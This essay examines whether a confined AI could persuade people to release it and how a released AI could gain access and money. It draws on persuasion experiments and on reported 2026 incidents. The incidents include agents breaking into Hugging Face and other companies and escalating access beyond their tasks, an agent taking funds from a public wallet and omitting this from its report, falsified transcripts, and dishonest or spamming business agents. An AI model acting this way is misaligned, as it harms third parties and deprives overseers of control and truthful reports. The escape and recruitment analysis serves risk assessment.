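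The AI's lead seems to come from the volume of text it produced. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. This suggests that making a confined AI write short messages slowly is a simple precaution, but it would help only partly, because an AI under those limits was still as persuasive as an elite debater with about eight hours of coaching.

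*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people, although models did better in conversation than with a single message.

The weak stand-in argument depends partly on whether future models will be much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompting up to 27%. On this trend, a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as the best ones of early 2025 would gain about 3 points, which would leave it far from irresistible. But the trend comes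 from chats of about nine minutes on political questions, and it may not hold for an AI that reasons far better than any model in the study.

AI-box players worry a good deal about what the other side knows about them, and Tuxedage advises against playing with friends because a friend can tailor the arguments. The experimental evidence that tailoring makes arguments more persuasive is weaker than it first looked. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people had short debates with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Some opponents were given basic demographic facts about the participant. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than when the opponent was human.

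The paper originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error, and the corrected difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the 19-model study, personalisation added less than half a point on average. In both experiments, the models had far less information about each participant than a housemate would have.

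In most of this research, people lose nothing by agreeing. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) instead paid people for correct answers in a quiz, and paid human persuaders when quiz takers chose the answers the persuaders argued for (*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*). In the main experiment, which had 1,242 participants, quiz takers chose a wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, argued for it, and 35% of the time when a human did. The gap between Claude and the humans is more informative than either figure alone, because each question had two possible answers and someone who ignored the chat and guessed would have been wrong half the time.

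Claude's influence also weakened over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence didn't. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people noticing that the AI was unreliable. A gatekeeper who dealt with the same AI for months would have many more chances to notice if it was unreliable.

### Changing a mind and breaking a rule

A gatekeeper who has been persuaded to release an AI still has to act. Some experiments have measured what people do after talking to an AI. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

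Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between the effect on people's opinions and the effect on whether they signed a petition. Supplying lots of facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

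An AI seeking release could do better by finding people who already sympathise with it and encouraging them to help than by trying to win over a hostile gatekeeper.

AI can also persuade people to give away small sums of money. In the fourth experiment of the study with the debaters, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional canvassers from a fundraising firm gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

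An AI's ability to talk people into committing money varies with the subject. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some people talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, while others read cards with arguments for the same side. Those who talked to the model about investments were more likely to stake a bonus on their chosen strategy than those who read the cards. On public policy and health, the model had no significant effect on whether people committed money. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics increased the share of its replies that contained them from 9% to 30%, but didn't consistently make it more successful.

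All of these acts are legal and respectable, and they require little sacrifice. A gatekeeper who releases an AI against instructions could lose a job and perhaps face prosecution, and has been warned about this situation. None of the experiments asked anyone to break a serious rule at personal risk, and it would be hard to run one that did. Akbulut and colleagues say it would be indefensible to cause participants real harm.

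Average effects are also a poor guide to the chance of release. Suppose a gatekeeper's willingness to open the box is 5 on a scale of 100, and the gatekeeper would act only at 90 or above. A typical shift of 13 points would raise it to 18. Release would require a gatekeeper who reacts far more strongly than average, and experiments that compare averages provide little evidence about reactions that occur in one person in several thousand.

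The persuasive effect mostly wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is a bigger problem for an AI that needs lasting help outside than for one that needs a gatekeeper to act once.

An AI might not have to persuade its gatekeeper. Most of the professional testers in Anthropic's coding study approved a dangerous command that no one had argued for. A tired gatekeeper who approves requests without reading them is probably easier to get past than a careful one.

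### People who have acted for a chatbot

People outside the laboratory have taken real risks for a chatbot. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, a claim that Google and other AI experts rejected. He had talked to it at length and published transcripts of their conversations. Lodewick (2022) reports in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* that Lemoine said LaMDA had asked him to find it a lawyer. He invited one to his house, and by his account LaMDA talked with the lawyer and chose to retain him.

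Google put Lemoine on paid leave, saying he had leaked confidential information. It also cited his attempt to hire a lawyer and his conversations with members of the House Judiciary Committee, according to Fortune (2022). So an employee of the company that built LaMDA, who knew what it was, broke the company's rules on its behalf, even though LaMDA was far weaker than today's models and there's no sign that it planned to recruit him.

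The lawyer's involvement changed very little for LaMDA, which stayed where it was. Lemoine described the lawyer as a small-time civil rights attorney who backed off when major firms began threatening him. Lemoine also said that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the lawyer started making filings, but Google denied this. Lemoine was willing to speak up for LaMDA publicly and find it representation, but nothing in these reports suggests that he tried to copy it or let it out.

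The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o had more success. After they protested against its withdrawal in August 2025, OpenAI restored the model to paying customers within days. These users broke no rules and gave up almost nothing by complaining, so they are closer to the people who signed petitions than to Lemoine. They succeeded because there were many of them; no single user could have changed the decision of the company that controlled the model.

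### Ten gatekeepers or ten thousand users

If each person an AI talks to has a probability p of helping it, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of n people will help is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 0.1% with ten people, about 10% with 1,000, and about 63% with 10,000.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one. If it were 1 in a million, an AI would need to talk to a million people to have the same 63% chance. A popular chatbot could do that, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, but a boxed AI with ten gatekeepers could not. AIs that are already on sale therefore have a better chance of persuading someone, though they also have less need to be let out.

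Assuming that people respond independently favors the AI, because people talk to each other and some of them will report an AI that asks for help. Suppose the AI approaches people one at a time, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping (p) and a 1 in 100 chance of reporting it (q), and a single report is enough to stop it. Its chance of finding a helper before someone reports it is p/(p + q), or about 1%, even if there is no limit to how many people it can approach.

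However, one report might not be enough to stop a commercial chatbot, and an AI that hints rather than asks may not prompt many reports. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for daily use. For some of them, it secretly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. On a five-point scale of how much the chatbot was trying to persuade them, this group rated it only 0.13 points higher than the control group did, and they used it about as much.

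But eight weeks of hints moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from a single openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten people in the secret group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to bring up economic topics more often. An AI recruiting through ordinary conversations would face a similar tradeoff, since making its arguments easier to notice would also make them easier to report. Velez and colleagues also note that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes.

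Another objection is that a willing helper may have nothing the AI needs. Most users of a chatbot can't release it or access its weights. They may have some money and a computer, but the people most eager to help an AI don't necessarily have the most to offer. If only one willing helper in 1,000 has what the AI needs, the chance per person falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, and the AI has to talk to 10 million people to get back to a 63% chance of finding such a helper.

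Employees of the company that runs the model are an exception, since many of them talk to it every day and some have access they could use to help release it. Lemoine was one such employee. If 3,000 employees with useful access talked to a model, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping it, the chance that at least one would help is about 26%. A rule that no employee can release the model alone would reduce the risk considerably, because the chance that at least two of the 3,000 would be willing is about 4%. Those two would also have to find each other, though an AI that talks to both could introduce them.

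## What access AI agents gained when they left their sandboxes in 2026

In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems without having to persuade a gatekeeper to let them out. Some exploited a flaw in their sandbox, some had been given an internet connection by mistake, and some had permission to be online. These incidents are the best available evidence on whether an AI that can reach the internet can take the first step after release, which is to gain use of other people's accounts and machines.

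### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent had to attack a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of text. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through a service on OpenAI's network, and that service could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 exercises that none of the company's models had solved, some of which may have no solution.

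Agents stuck on these exercises discovered that they could leave notes for each other inside the software service and use it to get online, neither of which OpenAI had intended. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

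The agents' access grew in stages. On July 9, one of them took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and the group used it as a base. On July 10, an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the public internet. By the afternoon of July 11, agents had used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own programs on its servers. By July 12, about three days after reaching the internet, they had administrator-level control of several groups of machines, some private data, and credentials for the company's databases, cloud services and internal messaging.

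The agents also used one account on each of four other services, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first statement. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read what was in the other two.

The agents did all this to get a passing score. They had already worked out how to produce the flags and could have passed by handing them in, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions.

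OpenAI reports that some agents stopped considering what would help with their assigned task and instead sought access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others risked failing their own exercise to run experiments for the other agents. Of the 2026 incidents described here, this comes closest to an AI gathering resources for general use. It gives the sufficiency view some support, because the agents started with a very narrow goal and still found that more access would help.

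Early on July 12 a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. One agent noticed that its access had expired and decided to wait. Another posted that a credential no longer worked.

OpenAI still didn't know that its models were responsible. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and going online without permission, but the people who dealt with an outage in July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its models were involved, according to The Decoder. On July 19, a security alert led the company to the agents, which had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

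### Tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents across seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models were attempting exercises that Irregular, an outside testing company, had built and that were much like those in ExploitGym. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did.

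Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but found a real one with a similar name. Over four runs, it took credentials, reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and deleted some records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library most Python software comes from. Fifteen computers installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that check new packages. The model obtained the owner's credentials from one of these computers and used them to get into that firm's live database.

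Mythos 5 also failed to pay for a phone number, though it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for online payment services. Its search for a number, including these attempts at payment, took roughly 260 of the run's 1,881 actions. It sought money only for this small purpose, so its failure is weak evidence of what a more determined attempt would achieve.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it realised the system was real. Anthropic then reran the episode from several points, and the model kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped only by luck. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems when it could not abort its task.

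Irregular was also running the tests in which Google's and Meta's models got out. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, during an exercise whose fictional target shared a real company's name. In two cases it used credentials it found in a public repository. It stopped once it identified the companies as real, and in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, Kerns (2026) adds that it reportedly took no information.

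Meta has disclosed much less. A spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) said that Meta's Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability at another firm, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would provide a full retrospective.

All of these cases stem from one contractor's mistakes, so they are weak evidence that sandboxes fail often. They are better evidence of what models do once online, because the models came from three different companies and all of them got into somebody's systems.

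### Agents with permission to be online

In the case of the Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI researchers had asked an internal agent to use the internet to look into public spending on medicines, and nobody had asked for any hacking. The tests, in which companies had told their models to hack something, therefore don't explain all of these incidents.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on June 19 the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, taken credentials or set up continuing access.

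Nobody noticed the breach for weeks. OpenAI had recorded it by August 12, during a review of billions of past runs, and emailed the Australian agency on September 10. The agency's security staff found the email the next day in a routine inbox check and confirmed the flaw on September 15. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Coker (2026) quotes the security researcher Ax Sharma, who concluded that if a laboratory with OpenAI's means can't see its own agent doing this in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either.

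OpenAI's agents also wrote about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), these agents were authorised to use the web, and researchers later found traces of them on more sites. Posting on a neglected wiki is far less serious than breaking into a company, but it gave the agents somewhere to keep messages outside OpenAI's systems at no cost.

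The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test that led to 17 unsanctioned actions, AAP reports. An agent in the institute's tests also used fake identities. The institute didn't name the agent, but Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that studies AI's capabilities and dangers, thought that it was Mythos 5 and that it apparently knew it was targeting a real person.

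### The incidents compared

As far as anyone has reported, the model weights stayed with the developer in every case. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) says that no agents left OpenAI's network.

| Agent | Starting point and aim | What it reached | Money or lasting control | What ended it, and when the developer knew |
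|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face (July) | No direct internet; pass hacking exercises | Hugging Face's servers, data and credentials; four accounts elsewhere; an application on Modal; an OpenAI cluster | No search for money reported; collected access for the group | Hugging Face locked them out after about three days; OpenAI noticed on July 19 |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Unintended internet; hacking exercise | Outside organisations' systems | None reported | Anthropic found the case in August |
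| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unintended internet; hacking exercise | One company's credentials and database | None reported | The victim hadn't noticed; Anthropic found the case in July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Unintended internet; hacking exercise | Code on 15 computers; one firm's credentials and database | Tried to get money and failed | PyPI removed the package within an hour; Anthropic found the case in July |
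| Anthropic research model | Unintended internet; hacking exercise | One company's application | None reported | The model stopped; Anthropic found the case in July |
| Gemini (May) | Unintended internet; hacking exercise | Three companies' systems | None reported | The model stopped; Irregular notified the laboratories in late July |
| Muse Spark | Unintended internet; hacking test | One company's systems | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
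| OpenAI agents, German wiki | Permitted internet; leave messages | A public wiki and other sites | None reported | Outside researchers exposed it in September; OpenAI already knew |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal (June) | Permitted internet; research on medical spending | Non-public files | No sign of continuing access | OpenAI found the case by August 12 |

When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the first three victims, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic didn't say which two, so the entry for Opus 4.7 needs a small qualification.

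### Access without an account of one's own

These agents owned nothing when they got online, as the separation view holds, but that mattered less than one might expect because other people had left usable credentials where an agent could find them. Gemini used such credentials in two of its three break-ins, and the attack on Hugging Face depended on them. Once inside one system, an agent could find credentials for the next. The Hugging Face agents started with a few users' accounts and ended up with the company's own credentials, and Mythos 5 got into a database using credentials that a scanner had leaked.

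An agent therefore doesn't need anyone to give it an account if it can find and use access that has been left exposed, which often took only basic skill. Anthropic says its models used simple techniques in the three cases it reported in July and found no complex vulnerabilities.

It is unclear how often attempts to break into outside systems would succeed, because nobody has published how many agents looked for a way in and failed. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online. That fraction isn't a success rate, because most of the test environments had no open connection and most of the models presumably never tried.

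The incidents give less support to the part of the sufficiency view that concerns people, because the agents got nearly all of their access from machines. At Hugging Face, some agents asked for private datasets in the normal way. A few requests succeeded, others got no reply, and the site turned some agents away as bots. One agent suggested politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but another rejected the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The fake identities in the British test are the main exception. So an AI on the internet can get a good deal of access without persuading anyone, but these cases don't show how much more it could get by trying to persuade people.

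### Why the access didn't last

The agents in these cases already had a very large resource in their developers' computing. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days, and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An AI that had to find its own hardware could not have mounted that attack. Relying on their developers' computing also made the agents vulnerable. When the coordinators stopped running on July 12, at the height of the attack, they could not continue it, whatever credentials they held. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model responsible for most of the attack.

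The stolen access was easy to take back. Hugging Face revoked keys and PyPI deleted a package, and the agents could not counter either action. They had gained access but hardly any resources, judging by who could take away what they had and how fast.

But somebody has to notice the break-in first. Hugging Face detected a noisy attack in which, by its own count, agents carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. Victims of quieter break-ins didn't know about them until the developers told them, and the developers took anything from weeks to more than half a year to find out. The view that letting an AI out is separate from giving it resources depends on obstacles that stop the AI, and these cases suggest that many organisations can't tell when an agent has got past theirs.

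It's also unclear how much the agents were trying to keep their access. An agent assigned to find a flag has no reason to hide a way back into a company's network after it has finished. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four cases, and no attempt to evade oversight. An AI trying to keep its access would presumably have behaved differently, for instance by spreading its accounts around and attracting less attention. The incidents provide no direct evidence of how long such an AI would have kept its access.

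The agents' last step at OpenAI, gaining administrator access to the company's own cluster, poses the biggest problem for the view that escaping confinement is separate from gaining resources. That access is closer to computing that an AI might use for itself than anything the agents held at Hugging Face, and an agent wouldn't have to move its weights to benefit. OpenAI's account doesn't describe the agents using the cluster to start copies of themselves, but they had spent most of a week working their way back into the company's network before anyone there realised.

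### Missing safeguards and the companies' own accounts

Most of these agents ran without protections that customers' agents have. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. It also thinks its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic reports that auto mode, its automatic checker, would have blocked two of its three main incidents. Both companies got these results afterwards, when they knew what to look for. The results are a reason to expect fewer break-ins from commercial agents, but not from an AI that has escaped those protections or never had them.

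The false statement that there was no internet further complicates Anthropic's cases. In July the company suggested that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew much of this in September. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said the system was real for about 1% of its actions.

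Anthropic also edited the record to make the internet look more real, then let the model continue. Mythos 5 became more likely to admit that its target might be real, but it was still about as likely to attack. It dropped its original plan only when told outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet. The mistaken briefing therefore explains some of what happened, though less than Anthropic first thought. In a simulated version of the episode, newer models took severely harmful action in roughly 30% of trials, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.

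Evidence about the agents' aims comes largely from the reasoning that models write out as they work, which can mislead. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Such reasoning may also be becoming less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found that the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

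Outsiders have checked only part of what happened. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's premises examining a period that OpenAI chose, and the company could redact non-public information from what they published. The later intrusion into OpenAI's own network was outside their remit. Because there was so much material, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of it, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently in small tests. METR, the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents with wider access.

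This list is probably incomplete. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, which it found only while gathering records for METR. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. The public learned of it because four researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

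## How a released AI could come to hold money

The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 collected passwords and data, but no money of any value. An operator could trust an AI with a budget, other people could give it money, or it could earn or steal money.

Many AIs can already spend from someone else's account, but hardly any has held money that nobody could quickly take back.

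### Budgets from an operator

An AI can get a budget as long as an operator expects it to spend the money usefully. Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco in 2026 with an AI manager called Luna. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Luna got a corporate credit card and $100,000 to work with. In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for outsiders who want to run organisations on the same software, which gives agents email, a phone, banking and a web browser.

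Most AI agents receive smaller budgets. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that was given a bank account containing $250 and a virtual Visa card worth $100, with instructions to grow a small app business. The agent spent $99.50 in 24 hours and brought in no new revenue.

Payment companies have built similar limits into products for ordinary customers. Visa and Mastercard announced systems for AI agents in April 2025. Instead of the customer's card number, the agent gets a substitute number that works only for that agent, within limits the customer sets. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, relies on a digitally signed record of what the customer authorised, such as one pair of shoes below a certain price. The same month, Stripe and OpenAI launched a system that gives the agent a payment token that works with a single seller, up to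 a maximum amount and for a limited time.

An agent with one of these tokens can spend in the customer's name, but the customer can cancel the token at any time. Each purchase also appears on the customer's statement, so an agent with aims of its own would have to disguise its purchases to keep the customer from objecting and cancelling the token.

Customers decide how strict an AI's spending limits are, though. Many Claude Code users have switched off permission requests, and customers may also switch off a spending limit that keeps interrupting useful purchases.

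Small budgets could also add up, because one model acts for many customers. If 10,000 customers each let their agent spend $100 a month, copies of the model can together spend up to $1 million a month. To use that money for a common purpose, the copies would have to coordinate, and each would have to buy something its own customer wouldn't question.

### Gifts

In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to support Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey, which posts on the social network X. The chatbot had discussed its need for money with Andreessen in public, and he described the payment as a grant with no conditions.

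That October, an anonymous developer launched a cryptocurrency named after a crude internet joke that Truth Terminal had been posting about. People sent some of the coins to a wallet associated with the chatbot, which promoted the currency to its followers. The currency's total market value passed $1 billion within weeks, and the coins in the wallet were worth more than $1 million on paper. The price later fell by more than 90%.

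Truth Terminal needed an audience and somewhere for people to send money, but no product or business plan. In controlled experiments, an AI raised the average charity donation by pennies, but an AI with a large audience can receive a large sum from a single donor who finds it interesting.

The chatbot never had sole control of any of this money, because Ayrey approved its posts and controlled the wallet. He could have stopped the spending or kept the coins. Gifts to an AI usually end up with a person in this way, so the AI depends on that person's goodwill.

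An escaped AI would also draw attention to itself by openly asking for donations. It could pose as a human instead, but that would be fraud, and donors who found out could report it.

### Earning money from customers

To earn money, an AI needs something to sell, a way to reach buyers and a way to collect payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested all three with a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The first shopkeeper, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Anthropic reports that the model ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. For a time, it told customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist.

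Newer models did better in the second phase, when they had improved tools and instructions to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. By December 2025, the business had expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. But the shopkeeper still could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase, and people stocked the shelves. An AI that is easily persuaded would also have trouble keeping its money. The shopkeeper's customers, most of whom worked for Anthropic, talked it into some strange decisions, such as announcing that a member of staff had become the company's chief executive.

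The profits are much larger in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives a figure of $14,428 for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, which cost about $104 to run, so a business like this would cover the cost of its AI many times over. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

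Some models traded dishonestly. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for sodas but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't paid for. A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 suspected that failing suppliers and unhappy customers were part of the test, so it placed only small orders, and it came twelfth.

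Selling to real customers has proved much harder. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test that began on November 30, 2026, three of the strongest public models each started five businesses, and all 15 lost money. Each business got $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments. The models had to invent something to sell and deliver it within 24 hours, and they couldn't contact strangers who hadn't asked to hear from them (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

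| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. The losses total $2,742 and don't include the cost of running the models.

Longer experiments have also lost money. By September, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. Another AI, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm that makes fewer than ten sales on most days. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on many days, running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

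The simulated and real results probably differ mostly because real customers are harder to find. In Vending-Bench, customers turn up automatically, in numbers that depend on the price, the weather and the season. In the 15 real businesses, every sale came through paid advertising on Google. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

Ignoring the rules of honest business hasn't helped AIs make money so far. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them so much spam that one complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 sent emails until its providers blocked it, then sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had never done. The seven agents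 earned nothing, but Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, so nobody knows whether any recipients would have paid.

All of this is weak evidence that a released AI couldn't earn a living. Few human founders make a profit in three days, and a shop or café makes little use of what AI does best. An AI could instead sell software or report security flaws to companies that pay for them, as the hypothetical agent in *Signals in the Noise* does. Today's models are very good at finding such flaws. The AI would then have trouble getting paid, because buyers of this kind of work usually ask for a name, a bank account and tax details.

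### Taking money

To steal money, an AI would need access to something valuable and a way to move it before the owner reacts. Two known cases come close to theft. Both involved cryptocurrency, and neither gave an AI money it could keep.

On June 26, 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed to pay fees on a test network, where the tokens have little real value. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that the model first tried to get free test tokens and failed. Without permission, it then searched 362 wallets whose recovery phrases (which work like passwords) were public, and paid the fees from one that had enough tokens.

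The model reasoned that using the wallet was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered the incident only three months later, on September 25, during an audit of old runs. The sum was trivial and the model took it only to finish its task, so the case reveals little about how an AI would steal a large amount. But the model did choose to take funds after the permitted way of getting them had failed.

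ROME, an experimental agent from a research laboratory associated with the Chinese company Alibaba, used graphics processors meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. Mining means doing calculations for a currency's network in return for new coins. ROME also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its assigned task didn't require them.

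The researchers regard the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. They learned of it when Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about traffic from their servers. Nothing in Live Science's account suggests that ROME kept any coins or tried to spend them. Mining on somebody else's machines also uses a lot of computing power, and the owner, who pays for it, has a reason to investigate.

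A more skilled thief could attack wallets or financial software directly. *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose* (Harvey, 2026) reports on a test in which an OpenAI coding model drained funds from vulnerable targets. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so of the four routes, theft is the one where current models are least likely to be limited by their abilities. But a thief that took real money would have victims looking for it, and it would need a way to spend the money.

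### Barriers in banking and law

Banks in most countries have to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. In the November test, Andon Labs supplied the accounts, so the models didn't have to pass this check, but some faced weaker checks on websites. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to. A false birth date can get an AI past a web form, but a bank will usually ask for an identity document and often a live image of a face. Human fraudsters already use AI to forge both, so the check makes opening an account harder but not impossible.

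An AI that gets an account can still lose it. Banks and payment companies watch for unusual transactions and can freeze the money while they investigate. A person with a frozen account can phone the bank or visit a branch with a passport, but an AI with a forged identity would risk exposure if it tried either.

Many payments are also reversible. A customer who pays by card can dispute the charge for months afterward, and the payment company may take the money back from the seller. This matters most for money obtained by deceit, since victims take time to notice. An AI would have to spend the money quickly or move it where it couldn't be taken back.

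The last barrier is that an AI isn't a legal person, and some US states, including Idaho and Utah, have passed laws against recognising it as one. An AI can't own property or be a party to a contract, so Andon Labs' founders signed the lease on Luna's shop. When an agent buys something for a customer, the law generally treats the customer as the buyer. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people also reviewed and carried out Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

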